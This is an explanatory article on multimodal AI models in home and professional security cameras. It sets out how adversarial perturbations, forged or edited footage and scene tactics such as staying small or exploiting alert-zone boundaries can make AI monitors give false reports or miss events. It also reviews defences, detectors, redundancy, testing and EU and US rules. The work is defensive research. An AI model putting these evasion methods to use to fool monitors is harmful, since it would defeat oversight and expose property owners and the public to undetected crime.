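Google began offering Gemini on its home cameras and doorbells in October 2025. When a camera records an event, Gemini describes it, for example as "dog barking and digging in garden", and the owner gets a short version as a phone alert. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* also lists a daily summary, the Home Brief, and a search box for questions such as when the dog walker came by. The search relies on the descriptions, so a wrong description can keep a clip out of the results.

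*Google Home cameras are getting smarter with audio-aware alerts* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the descriptions can now include sounds such as breaking glass and footsteps. But the camera first has to detect motion, a person, an animal, a package or a vehicle, so the sound alone of a window breaking out of view would not produce a description.

Amazon sells similar features under two brands, Ring and Blink. According to Amazon, Ring's descriptions cover only the main subject that caused the motion alert and what that subject is doing. Ring also has a beta feature that sends alerts only for unusual events. Blink compares descriptions to decide whether several motion alerts belong to the same activity, and combines those that do into one alert (Blink, 2026). If Blink's model described two visitors in the same words, the owner might get one alert instead of two.

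Professional systems use the models in much the same way. Milestone Systems (2026), which makes software for managing security cameras, offers search in everyday language and automatic written summaries. After a traffic accident, an operator can describe the vehicle, find it on dozens of cameras and have the software write the incident report. *Ambient.ai Introduces New Agentic Physical Security Capabilities for Monitoring and Investigations* (2026) describes an agent that monitors every camera on a site and displays the single most relevant event every 60 seconds. If two incidents happened in the same minute, the agent would presumably display only one of them.

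Gemini's reports can also trigger actions without anyone reading them. Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations* describes this feature, which Google introduced in May 2026. Users write rules in plain words, and 9to5Google's *Google Home can now use what cameras see as automation starters* gives "Car door left open" as an example of a possible trigger. A rule can carry out actions such as locking a door, arming an alarm or switching off a camera. Google's *Supported automation starters, conditions & actions* warns that camera detection "may not always be reliable" and that lighting, camera position and weather affect it.

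### Ordinary mistakes

Users have reported many wrong descriptions that nobody caused on purpose. In November 2025 a reviewer at 9to5Google found that Gemini had described his disc golf cart as a bicycle. When his wife took out the rubbish, it said she had put a package on the porch. Partway through an afternoon of gardening, it switched to describing his leaf blower as a rake.

The same review cites a more serious case from The Verge. When a homeowner walked past the camera with a shotgun, Gemini called the gun a "garden tool". In another summary, it did not mention a knife. Anyone who later searched that household's footage for a gun might not find the clip.

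Mistakes happen in the other direction too. An Australian user said Gemini labelled cats as raccoons, which do not live wild in Australia, and kangaroos and wallabies as people, according to Android Authority's *Gemini’s camera AI thinks Aussie wildlife are people and cats are raccoons*. Other users quoted in the article said it reported a passing car's headlights as a person moving in the room, and produced a daily summary of activity in a house that had been empty for 24 hours.

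These anecdotes don't give an error rate, and people are more likely to post about a mistake than about a correct alert. None of them involved an attacker, but such mistakes make an attacker's work easier, because an owner who has seen a dozen silly descriptions has little reason to suspect that an attacker caused the next one.

### Forcing a false report

In *FrameShield*, Nafez, Vasei and colleagues (2025) deliberately caused such errors in two research systems that look for unusual events in surveillance footage. Holmes-VAU gives 12 evenly spaced frames to a small multimodal model and asks it about any anomalies. LAVAD captions frames with another model, BLIP-2, and computes an anomaly score from the captions.

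The researchers had the weights of both models and used output forcing, with 1,000 rounds of projected gradient descent. For normal videos, they forced the answer that two cars had been in an accident. For videos of real incidents, they forced the answer that there was no abnormal event and everything was normal.

They measured the damage with the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability

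A = P(score of an abnormal frame > score of a normal frame).

The table gives the results on two standard collections of surveillance video, ShanghaiTech and UCF-Crime. A perfect detector scores 100 percent, and guessing scores 50 percent. The last row shows FrameShield, the researchers' own detector, which they trained to resist attacks.

| System | ShanghaiTech, before and after | UCF-Crime, before and after |
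|---|---|---|
| Holmes-VAU | 95.6%, 16.0% | 88.9%, 14.2% |
| LAVAD | 91.0%, 21.4% | 80.3%, 18.7% |
| FrameShield | 89.5%, 87.1% | 80.2%, 78.7% |

A score of 14.2 percent means that a frame from a real incident outscored a normal frame only about one time in seven. The scores fell far below 50 because the attack made quiet videos look eventful as well as making eventful ones look quiet. A burglar would only need to make one eventful clip look quiet, and these figures don't measure how well that would work alone.

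Older detectors that don't generate text did even worse, with scores between 0 and 12 percent on UCF-Crime. Nafez and colleagues take this as a sign that the multimodal systems are somewhat more robust. But the attack on the older detectors changed each frame's score directly, while the attack on the multimodal systems could change scores only through a caption, so the gap may be due more to the attacks than to the systems' robustness.

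The study's standard budget is 0.5/255, half of one step in an 8-bit pixel value. No viewer could see so small a change, and an ordinary 8-bit video file can't store it. Saving the altered frames would round each half-step to zero or a whole step, and compression would then change the values again. The attack as tested therefore suits someone who can change pixel values inside the monitoring software just before they reach the model. A budget that a file can store might still be enough. At 1/255, token alignment replaced the scene in over a third of clips, though that attack also assumed the frames reached the model without loss.

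### What FrameShield recovers

FrameShield is a separate detector and does not repair Holmes-VAU or LAVAD. It compares each group of 16 frames with the words "normal" and "abnormal" and returns a score, so it cannot write a summary or answer a question.

Its training addresses a problem with how these detectors learn. People usually label only whole videos, because labelling frames takes too long. The detector therefore scores every frame and uses the highest score for the video,

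s = max( f(x₁), …, f(x_k) ),

where f(xᵢ) is the score of frame i. The gradient of s depends only on the frame with the highest score. A perturbation computed from it changes that one frame, and a detector trained on such perturbations learns to resist them only there. An attacker can alter all the frames. On ShanghaiTech, a detector trained this way scored 37.1 percent under attack, compared with FrameShield's 87.1.

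FrameShield gives each group of frames its own label. For real incidents, the labels come from an earlier version of the detector and are often wrong, so the researchers also made artificial incidents whose timing they knew exactly. To make one, they took a normal video, badly distorted its main object, and moved the distorted patch along a curve through the following frames. They then trained the detector on perturbed versions of all the videos.

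The recovery is smaller than it looks from the table, because the overall score also reflects how well the model tells videos of incidents from videos in which nothing happens, which is easier than finding the incident within a video. Within the UCF-Crime videos that contain an incident, FrameShield scored 60.1 percent before the attack and 53.4 percent after it, so it was little better than guessing at which frames showed the crime. Without the artificial incidents, the score after the attack was 15.4 percent.

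Operators would also lose some accuracy on ordinary footage, since Holmes-VAU scored almost nine points higher on unaltered UCF-Crime videos. When Nafez and colleagues trained their detector against changes of one or two whole steps, it performed close to chance even without an attack. So their main results show protection against changes too small for an ordinary video file to store.

Attacks that lacked access to the model's weights did much less damage. Two query-based attacks lowered FrameShield's UCF-Crime score by less than a point. This comparison did not include those attacks on Holmes-VAU or LAVAD, so it doesn't show what someone without the weights could do to an undefended system.

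### What an attacker has to control

Most people who want to deceive a security camera can't change its software. They may control only what happens in front of it, or they may have gained access to the camera, its connection or the stored recording.

| Attacker controls | Changing pixels | A file with two pictures | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scene | only with visible patterns or words | no | yes, if the event is brief, small or outside the alert area |
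| The camera | only through its internal software | not in ordinary video formats | yes, by turning or covering it |
| The live stream | yes, if the change survives compression | only if the receiver accepts a suitable format | yes, by replacing frames |
| The stored file | yes | only if the system accepts a suitable format | yes, by editing |

Someone who controls only the scene cannot set pixel values. They could wear or carry a printed pattern, but it would have to work at changing distances and in changing light, as on the road. An intruder can exploit a model's omissions without preparing a pattern, by trying to appear small in the frame and only briefly. The open models in the omission experiments missed most harmful content that was small or brief.

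An intruder could also exploit the products' own filters. A Google user can mark an Activity Zone, the part of the view that should trigger alerts, and Sharma reports that Google has made the boundaries more precise on its newest wired cameras to reduce false alerts from movement just outside. That precision also helps an intruder who knows where the boundary is. Ring might mainly describe a delivery driver in the foreground while somebody in the background tries a car door. These tricks would need no technical skill, but no study has tested them on the products.

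How much an attacker can do with access to the camera itself depends on the kind of access. A person with a ladder can turn the camera towards a wall, which an operator who looks at the picture will notice. A person who has broken into the camera's internal software can change the video before it leaves the camera, which gives them the same power as someone who controls the stream.

Altering a live stream is harder than altering a file because the attacker has little time to compute the changes. The attacks above took hundreds of rounds of computation for each clip, while a live camera sends a new frame every few hundredths of a second. A fixed perturbation, computed in advance and added to every frame, would avoid the delay but would still have to work after the video is compressed. An attacker who can alter the stream could more simply replace it with earlier footage of an empty corridor,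 which would fool the guards as well as the model.

An attacker has time to prepare when the video is a stored file, as with recorded drives. The attacker could be an employee with access to the archive or a member of the public who hands over a clip.

The transparency attack of AlphaDog and α-Cloak does not work on ordinary camera footage. The usual camera versions of H.264 and HEVC, the two most common video compression formats, store one brightness value and two colour values but no transparency value (α), so the file cannot hold a second picture.

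Some systems send the model still images instead. At Genesis Security, a company in Puerto Rico, the software that filters alerts receives JPEG images when a camera detects motion, according to Milestone Systems' *Genesis Security Reduces False Alarms by 62%* (2026). JPEG also blocks the attack because it has no alpha channel. The attack remains possible where a service accepts video uploads in formats that have one, as a police website that collects clips from witnesses might.

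### Detecting manipulated footage

An attacker who can edit the recording doesn't have to deceive the model. *Video Forgery Detection for Surveillance Cameras* (Tayfor, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) reviews the older editing methods. A forger can delete the frames that show an event, replace them with copies of other frames, or insert frames from another video. A forger can also crop the picture and enlarge what remains to remove a person near the edge.

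After an edit like that, a person reviewing the clip is shown the same false recording as the model and will agree with its output. A perturbation leaves the event visible to anyone who opens the clip, so it helps the attacker only until someone does.

A camera can protect a recording by adding a digital signature or a hidden watermark as it records. Later changes to the footage then show up as a mismatch. This requires suitable hardware from the start, and most recordings have no such mark, so investigators have to look for traces of the edit itself. For example, every sensor leaves a faint, fixed pattern of noise, and enlarging the picture stretches it. In a test that Tayfor and colleagues describe, a method based on this pattern caught more than 98 percent of crop-and-enlarge forgeries without false alarms, provided that the researchers kept adjusting its settings for scale and quality.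 The forgeries came from only 120 original videos, and the test doesn't show how well the method detects other kinds of edit.

Video generators have made forgery much easier, and current detectors perform poorly on their output. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, tested 18 detectors in November 2026 on 10,000 clips, about 70 percent of them fake. Some of the fakes were new videos generated from a real first frame. In others, software had replaced a person, changed the lighting or extended a real clip. The clips include surveillance, crime, disaster and war footage, and each went through one to 20 rounds of the kind of compression that social media platforms apply.

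The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 1 percent of real videos. At that setting, WaveRep caught the most fakes, 14 percent. D3, which was best overall at ranking fakes above real videos, caught 1.3 percent, no better than chance. On a site that receives 10,000 genuine clips a day, either detector would wrongly flag 100 of them and still miss most forgeries.

Seven of the detectors use multimodal models, and most of these labelled nearly every video as real. They did worst on CCTV footage and on footage of war, crime, accidents and disasters. The share of these fakes that Ivy-xDetector caught at its normal setting was 14 percentage points lower than for other fakes, or about a third of the level. Skyra-RL's share was 13 points lower. Liu and colleagues suggest that people expect real footage of such events to be blurry and chaotic, which makes the fakes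 look plausible. They group these subjects together, so the drops are not specific to surveillance footage.

Camera faults caused the opposite error. The rate at which D3 wrongly flagged real videos rose by 39 percentage points when the videos had defects such as the grain that appears in low light. Cheap cameras would often produce that grain at night.

Compression explains part of the failure. Before the simulated reposting, WaveRep scored 93 percent on the measure used in the FrameShield table, but its score fell close to 50 percent within five rounds of compression. A recording taken straight from an operator's own archive has not been repeatedly compressed in this way, so WaveRep might do considerably better on it than on clips that arrive by WhatsApp or from social media.

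People didn't do well either. In a small survey, 225 students and specialists judged 22 of the clips and were right 55 percent of the time, the score they would have got by calling every clip fake. The specialists did no better than the students.

These results do not cover the other attacks in this section. The detectors look for signs that software generated or edited the scene, so a clip may pass even if ten seconds are missing or it contains a perturbation of 4/255.

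### The clips that nobody reviews

Suppose a site records 10,000 clips a day and 10 of them show a real event. A model detects 90 percent of the events and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the other clips. The number of clips that staff have to review is

0.90 · 10 + 0.01 · 9,990 = 9 + 99.9 ≈ 109.

Reviewing only the alarms saves a lot of work, since 109 clips at half a minute each take less than an hour. But only one alarm in twelve shows a real event, and people tend to miss real targets more often when they are rare. The tenth event is among the 9,891 clips that raised no alarm, so staff who review only alarms will not see it.

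Real sites can be much larger. Genesis Security's operators used to receive more than 96,000 alerts a day, and the filter cut this to about 37,000, a 62 percent reduction, according to Milestone Systems. That percentage doesn't show how many of the roughly 59,000 discarded alerts were real. If one in 10,000 was, the operators would miss about six real threats a day.

Randomly checking the clips that the model did not flag helps little unless staff check many of them. If they check 1 percent, they review another 99 clips a day, which nearly doubles their work, and have a 1 percent chance of finding the missed event. To have a 50 percent chance, they would have to watch half of the unflagged clips, or almost 5,000 a day.

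The check is better at revealing that the model misses events. If the model misses one event a day, the check would find three or four a year on average, and multiplying the number found by 100 gives a rough estimate of the total missed. The estimate takes time because the check has a 74 percent chance (0.99³⁰) of finding none in a 30-day month.

People discover some missed events anyway. If someone finds a broken lock in the morning, they can go through the night's footage by time and will see the burglar even in a perturbed clip. If they type "person at the back door" into a search box instead, the search may miss the clip because of the same false description that prevented the alarm.

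The 90 percent detection rate also applies to ordinary events, not to one that an attacker has chosen to hide. If one of the 10 events is a burglary that the attacker can reliably hide from the system, the expected number of alarms falls from 108.9 to 108. The number of false alarms would vary by about 10 from day to day by chance, so nobody could tell from the daily count that the system had missed the burglary.

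An attacker could also force false alarms, as the accident caption did. If the false alarm rate rose from 1 to 5 percent, staff would have about 509 clips to review, which would take more than four hours instead of one. The real events would still be among the alarms, but staff would reach some of them hours late.

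## Defences, and what has to surround the model

Because people don't open most clips, operators would like the model to judge them correctly on its own. Researchers have tried cleaning the image before the model receives it, training a more robust vision encoder, flagging suspicious images, and giving the model more time to reason.

A defence can look much better than it is if researchers test it only on pictures that somebody altered without knowing about it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker includes the defence in the calculation. If the operator's software applies a filter T to every picture, the attacker minimises

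L(T(x + δ), t)

instead of L(x + δ, t). If the filter is random, the attacker averages the loss over many random draws.

### Cleaning the picture

The easiest defences to deploy process the picture to try to destroy the perturbation without damaging the scene. They need no retraining and work with closed models such as Gemini. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tried eight of them on 50 pictures that VISTA had altered at 16/255. The table shows how often the model's description still matched the attacker's scene, at the lenient similarity threshold of 0.3.

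| Processing | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 94% |
| JPEG compression, three quality levels | 90–94% | 90–96% |
| Resizing to 512 or 768 pixels | 90–92% | 94–96% |
| Added random noise | 68% | 68% |
| Median filter | 78% | 64% |
| Averaging neighbouring pixels | 62% | 56% |

Compression and resizing made almost no difference. JPEG mainly discards fine detail, but VISTA's perturbations also contain broader shapes that follow the objects in the picture. Noise and smoothing helped more, but even with averaging, the attack still succeeded on more than half of the pictures sent to GPT-5. Smoothing also blurs lettering and distant faces, and the paper gives no scores for pictures that were filtered but not attacked.

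The researchers applied the filters to finished pictures, so the attack was not designed to withstand filtering. An attacker who expected averaging could account for it when computing the attack and would probably do better. The sample was also small, at 50 pictures, so a measured rate of 68 percent is compatible with a true rate from 54 to 79 percent.

Random noise has been tested more rigorously. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, the researchers added noise to pictures before they reached LLaVA with its ordinary CLIP encoder. The noise barely worsened descriptions of clean pictures, and it raised scores on altered pictures from almost zero to about the level of a specially trained encoder. Perturbations are fragile, so noise easily disrupts them. As the noise increased, the cosine similarity between the encodings of an altered picture and its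 clean original rose from 0.53 to 0.71. The noise still helped against an attacker who averaged over noisy copies, but the paper acknowledges that this benefit does not extend to a fully white-box attacker who adapts to the defence.

The same study retested adding random characters to the question, a defence that had seemed to have almost no downside. It helped only marginally against a stronger attack that uses several reference captions and then retries the pictures on which it first failed.

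Purification goes further than filtering by having an image generator add noise to the picture and then redraw it, which should remove the perturbation along with the noise. Researchers have applied this to multimodal models, but the work the study cites concerns pictures designed to elicit forbidden content, so it is little evidence of whether purification helps against pictures that make a model report a false scene. Redrawing every frame would also take far more computation than blurring it. A generator that fills in plausible detail might also change a number plate or remove a small figure by a fence.

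### Training the vision encoder

An operator who has a model's weights can replace its vision encoder with one trained to resist perturbations. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, proposed a method called FARE, which starts from the finished CLIP encoder and attacks it throughout a short period of further training. For each picture x, the training minimises

max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖², with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i,

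where φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the new one. The maximum picks out the perturbation that moves the encoding furthest. Training then pulls that encoding back to where the original encoder had put the clean picture. Clean pictures keep roughly their old encodings, so the new encoder fits into an existing model without retraining the rest. The extra training takes about 0.2 percent of the computation that went into CLIP.

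The researchers attacked the defended LLaVA with full access to it, including the new encoder. They tried to make LLaVA output six different texts, such as advice to sell one's stocks, using 25 pictures for each text. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, the attack succeeded all 150 times against the original encoder and never against the FARE encoder trained at that budget. They ran the attack for 10,000 rounds per picture because it was much weaker with 500.

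At a perturbation of 4/255, the FARE encoder would protect a camera operator from a scripted report, but an attacker could still make most of the model's answers wrong. When the attacker aimed only to spoil the answers, accuracy on questions about everyday photographs fell from 68 percent on clean pictures to 31 percent. With the original encoder, it fell from 75 percent to zero.

The new encoder also makes LLaVA less accurate on ordinary pictures. Accuracy on questions about text in a picture fell from 37 to 28 percent, which suggests that the model may also get worse at reading number plates. The F1 score for judging whether an object is present fell from 84.5 to 76.3.

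Attackers without the FARE encoder's weights had little success. LLaVA's captions for pictures altered at 4/255 to fool the ordinary model scored 3 with the original encoder and 105 with the FARE encoder, about the same as for clean pictures. But Schlarmann and colleagues have published their encoders, so an attacker who suspects an operator uses one can compute the perturbation on it.

FARE's protection weakens quickly when perturbations exceed the size used in training. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* found that targeted attacks on it largely succeeded again at 8/255. The study also tested an encoder adversarially trained on a web-scale collection of captioned images. The researchers trained LLaVA with this encoder, and one version also used altered images at that stage. The table gives average caption scores on two datasets. The attacker had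 full access to each model.

| Vision encoder in LLaVA | Clean | 8/255 | 8/255, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| FARE | 88 | 39 | 13 |
| Web-scale robust encoder | 96 | 64 | 42 |
| The same, with LLaVA also trained on altered pictures | 92 | 65 | 44 |

The web-scale encoder loses less performance on clean pictures and retains more under attack, but it needs a much larger training run. Training LLaVA on altered pictures works only if the encoder is already robust. With the original CLIP encoder, the same training cut the score on clean pictures from 100 to 55 and left a score of zero under the stronger attack.

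The most recent successor to FARE covered here brings smaller gains. Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, train two encoders side by side. One learns to keep its encodings stable, as in FARE, and the other learns to keep matching pictures with the right labels. Each also learns from the other, and a running average of their weights becomes the final encoder, called CARE. When LLaVA was attacked at 4/255, CARE averaged 23 percent on two sets of questions and FARE 21 percent, and the two tied on captions. On clean questions, CARE was three points worse. The FARE figures match those Schlarmann and colleagues published in 2024, so the two encoders may not have faced identical attacks, which could explain the two-point lead.

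None of these encoder studies measured false descriptions at 16/255, the perturbation limit at which VISTA achieved its high success rates, and all of them used still pictures. Customers also cannot replace the encoder in closed services such as Gemini or GPT-6.

### Detecting altered pictures

A detector tries to flag altered pictures for someone to check, without changing the model. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, October 2026) presents one that compares each picture with 70 general phrases about things such as animals, vehicles, people and food. A CLIP-type model gives each phrase a similarity score, so the detector works with 70 numbers instead of written answers. It checks whether related phrases score alike, how far the scores are from those of clean pictures, and how much they change when software slightly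 shifts or blurs the picture. A small network combines 43 such measurements into one score.

On the measure used for FrameShield, where guessing scores 50 percent, the detector scored 91 to 99.95 percent on the kind of attack it was trained on and 90 to 99.8 percent on other kinds. Its score fell to 77 to 86 percent when attackers also optimised their attacks to evade the detector.

Even the results from easier tests imply many false alarms. In one test against a familiar attack, the detector caught 93 percent of altered pictures at a setting that wrongly flagged 5 percent of clean ones. For a camera sampled once per second, which produces 86,400 frames a day, that would mean about 4,320 false alarms daily. Computing time is less of a problem. The detector takes about 30 milliseconds per picture on a data-centre chip, compared with 6 for a simple check of the model's confidence, so one chip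 could handle about 34 cameras sampled once per second.

The pictures in these tests were small, 32 by 32 pixels in one collection, and the targets were CLIP models used as classifiers. Nobody has shown that the detector protects a model that writes descriptions. The detector also does not always beat simpler methods. On one of the three collections, with one of the encoders, the confidence check did better against four of five attacks, although that check needs a fixed list of labels.

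Token alignment might be especially hard to detect this way, because the 70 scores could look normal for the photograph that the tokens imitate. The shifted and blurred copies might still reveal the attack, but the study did not test attacks of this kind.

### More time to reason

Another defence is to have the model use more computation on each answer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025). Longer reasoning made the models more resistant to a variety of attacks without any training against them, and in many cases the attacks' success rate fell towards zero, "with important exceptions". The researchers also devised new attacks aimed at reasoning models. Longer reasoning makes every answer slower and more expensive, whether or not anyone is attacking.

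Reasoning helps much less when the false information comes from the picture's encoding. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested models on the pictures that Dong and colleagues had altered to attack Bard. In one test, LLaVA described each picture and Claude classified it from the description. Giving Claude 16,000 tokens of extended thinking did not make it more robust, presumably because the description was already wrong. OpenAI's o1, which received the pictures directly, did far worse on them than on clean ones. Models with adversarially trained encoders were more robust than either.

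VISTA's pictures gave similar results on other reasoning models, succeeding 81 percent of the time on OpenAI's o3 and 57 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking on. The attack was not adapted to models that reason. Such a model could notice that a description conflicts with other evidence, such as a door sensor's log, but only if the system supplies that evidence.

### What a guarantee covers

All these results depend on which attacks the researchers tried, whereas certified robustness is a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change an answer. Jain and colleagues describe one method that works with large networks, randomised smoothing. The software adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label comes up with probability p, no perturbation shorter than R = σ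 · Φ⁻¹(p) can change the result. Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5 and p is 99 percent, R is 1.16. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour picture by just 1/255 gives a length of 1.52, which is already outside the guarantee. The guarantee also applies only to the label staying the same, and the label may have been wrong from the start. Votes are harder to count when the model writes open-ended text, because a hundred noisy copies of a street scene may produce a hundred different sentences, and the software would have to decide which of them mean the same thing. Jain and colleagues conclude that certification suits single components such as encoders, and that certifying a whole model through to its written answer remains difficult. A monitor that answers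 one fixed question with yes or no would be a more realistic candidate.

### When a second monitor helps

An operator who does not trust one monitor may add another. Suppose each misses 10 percent of events and an alarm from either is enough. If the misses are independent, both monitors miss

0.1 · 0.1 = 1 percent.

Ordinary misses are seldom independent, because a dark or distant event is hard for every model. If each monitor misses 10 percent of events, and half of those are events that neither can see, both will miss about 5.3 percent of events even when their other misses are independent. If all their misses were independent, both would miss only 1 percent. A second monitor also nearly doubles false alarms, from 1 percent of quiet clips to 2, if the two monitors raise them on different clips.

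A deliberate attack is worse. If one altered picture fools the first monitor with probability a and the second with probability b, it fools both with a probability of at least

a + b − 1.

If two models each give the same false report on 90 percent of the altered pictures, both are fooled on at least 80 percent, however different the models are. They disagree on at most 20 percent, so disagreement is also a poor alarm. When they agree, an operator may take the false report as confirmed.

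VISTA's results on closed models come close to this case. The pictures that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy made without querying those models fooled GPT-5 93 percent of the time, Gemini-3.5-Flash 81 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 64 percent. At least 74 percent of the pictures must therefore have fooled both GPT-5 and Gemini, which is enough to defeat a majority vote of the three models, and at least 38 percent must have fooled all three. How much a second model helps can change from one attack to the next. Against the older M-Attack, which fooled Claude only 9 percent of the time, adding Claude would have exposed most of the pictures that fooled GPT-5.

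An addition helps more if an attack on the model's vision does not affect it. The table shows what several additions can expose.

| Addition | Altered pixels | File with two pictures | Event the model left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second multimodal model | sometimes | if it decodes the file differently | if it sees other frames or reads them better |
| Door contact, motion sensor or lidar | if the event triggers it | if the event triggers it | if the event triggers it |
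| Person viewing the model's frames | yes | if they also play the original file | if one of the frames shows it |
| Random audit of full recordings | in the clips it covers | in the clips it covers | in the clips it covers |

A door contact cannot identify what came through the door, but changing the pixels will not stop it from registering that the door opened. Its separate log can also reveal a mismatch with an edited recording, which neither the second model nor the person viewing the frames could find from the video alone.

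A human reviewer has to see both the exact frames the model received and the original recording. If the model's frames show an empty road, someone who sees only those frames has no reason to doubt a report of an empty road. It would help if reviewers wrote down what they saw before reading the model's answer, because otherwise they may accept a fluent description and look only for the things it mentions.

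An attacker cannot know which clips a random audit will cover. Checking 1 percent of clips will probably miss a single hidden event, but someone who hides 69 events has only an even chance of escaping every check. Random audits are therefore more useful against an employee who keeps tampering with the archive than against a one-time burglar.

### What a test should report

A buyer can learn little about a monitoring system from a single success rate. A useful test first measures the system's errors on clean footage from the site, by day and by night, and reports misses and false alarms separately. Overall accuracy hides misses when events are rare. If 10 of 10,000 clips show an event, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.9 percent accurate.

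The test also needs many events. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1 percent of events takes 299 events without a miss. Few sites have that many real intrusions on file, so testers would have to stage some. FARE's result of 0 out of 150 is impressive, but still compatible with a true success rate of about 2 percent.

For the results under attack, the report should state whether the attacker had access to the weights, only the encoder, a limited number of queries, or nothing. It should also state whether the attacker knew about the defence and how long each attack ran. The noise defence for LLaVA held up against one informed attacker but not against another with more complete access, so calling it "robust to adaptive attacks" would be too vague.

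The perturbation budget matters as much, so testers should try several and report the PSNR for each. They should also include visible changes, such as printed patches and written signs. Before testing, they should save the altered video as an ordinary file, so that the test covers only changes a file can store.

The test should then run through the operator's whole pipeline, including compression, decoding, frame sampling, resizing, the model, its prompt and the rule that turns an answer into an alarm. Each of these can weaken an attack or create a new vulnerability. Most of the defences above have results only for small still pictures sent straight to a model. A system that passes tests on such pictures could still miss an event because the software never sampled the frames that showed it. Denser sampling only partly solves this problem.

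The test report should give separate figures for misses and false alarms under attack too, because a burglar wants to cause misses, while someone trying to overwhelm the guards wants to cause false alarms. The report should also name the exact model version, and the operator should repeat the test after an update. A provider can replace the model without changing anything the operator sees.

### Legal duties

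Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep it throughout their life. Their instructions must state their accuracy and how the provider measured it. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, including inputs designed to make a model err, which the Act calls "adversarial examples or model evasion". The article also mentions redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as a way to achieve robustness. It does not specify a maximum error rate, or the size of pixel changes and level of attacker access that a system must withstand.

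The wording fits perturbations well, but it fits a file with two pictures less well, because the model itself may make no mistake. The same article also requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its output, and this seems to include vulnerabilities in the software that decodes the file. When the model misses a brief event and no attacker is involved, the duty of accuracy applies.

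These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The listed uses include certain systems for biometric identification, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

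Article 15 may not apply to many of these systems. A home camera that describes visitors without identifying them is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses merely because it films people. Cars come under the EU's vehicle approval rules. The Act's requirements are to be taken into account in future rules of that kind, so Article 15 does not bind carmakers directly.

In the United States, NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks is voluntary guidance and does not require testing. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage of the system's life when they happen. Under this taxonomy, a perturbation that makes a monitor report that an occupied car park is empty is an evasion attack that violates the system's integrity. Buyers can use these categories in a contract to specify which attacks a supplier must test against, but they have to set the acceptable rates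 of misses and false alarms themselves.
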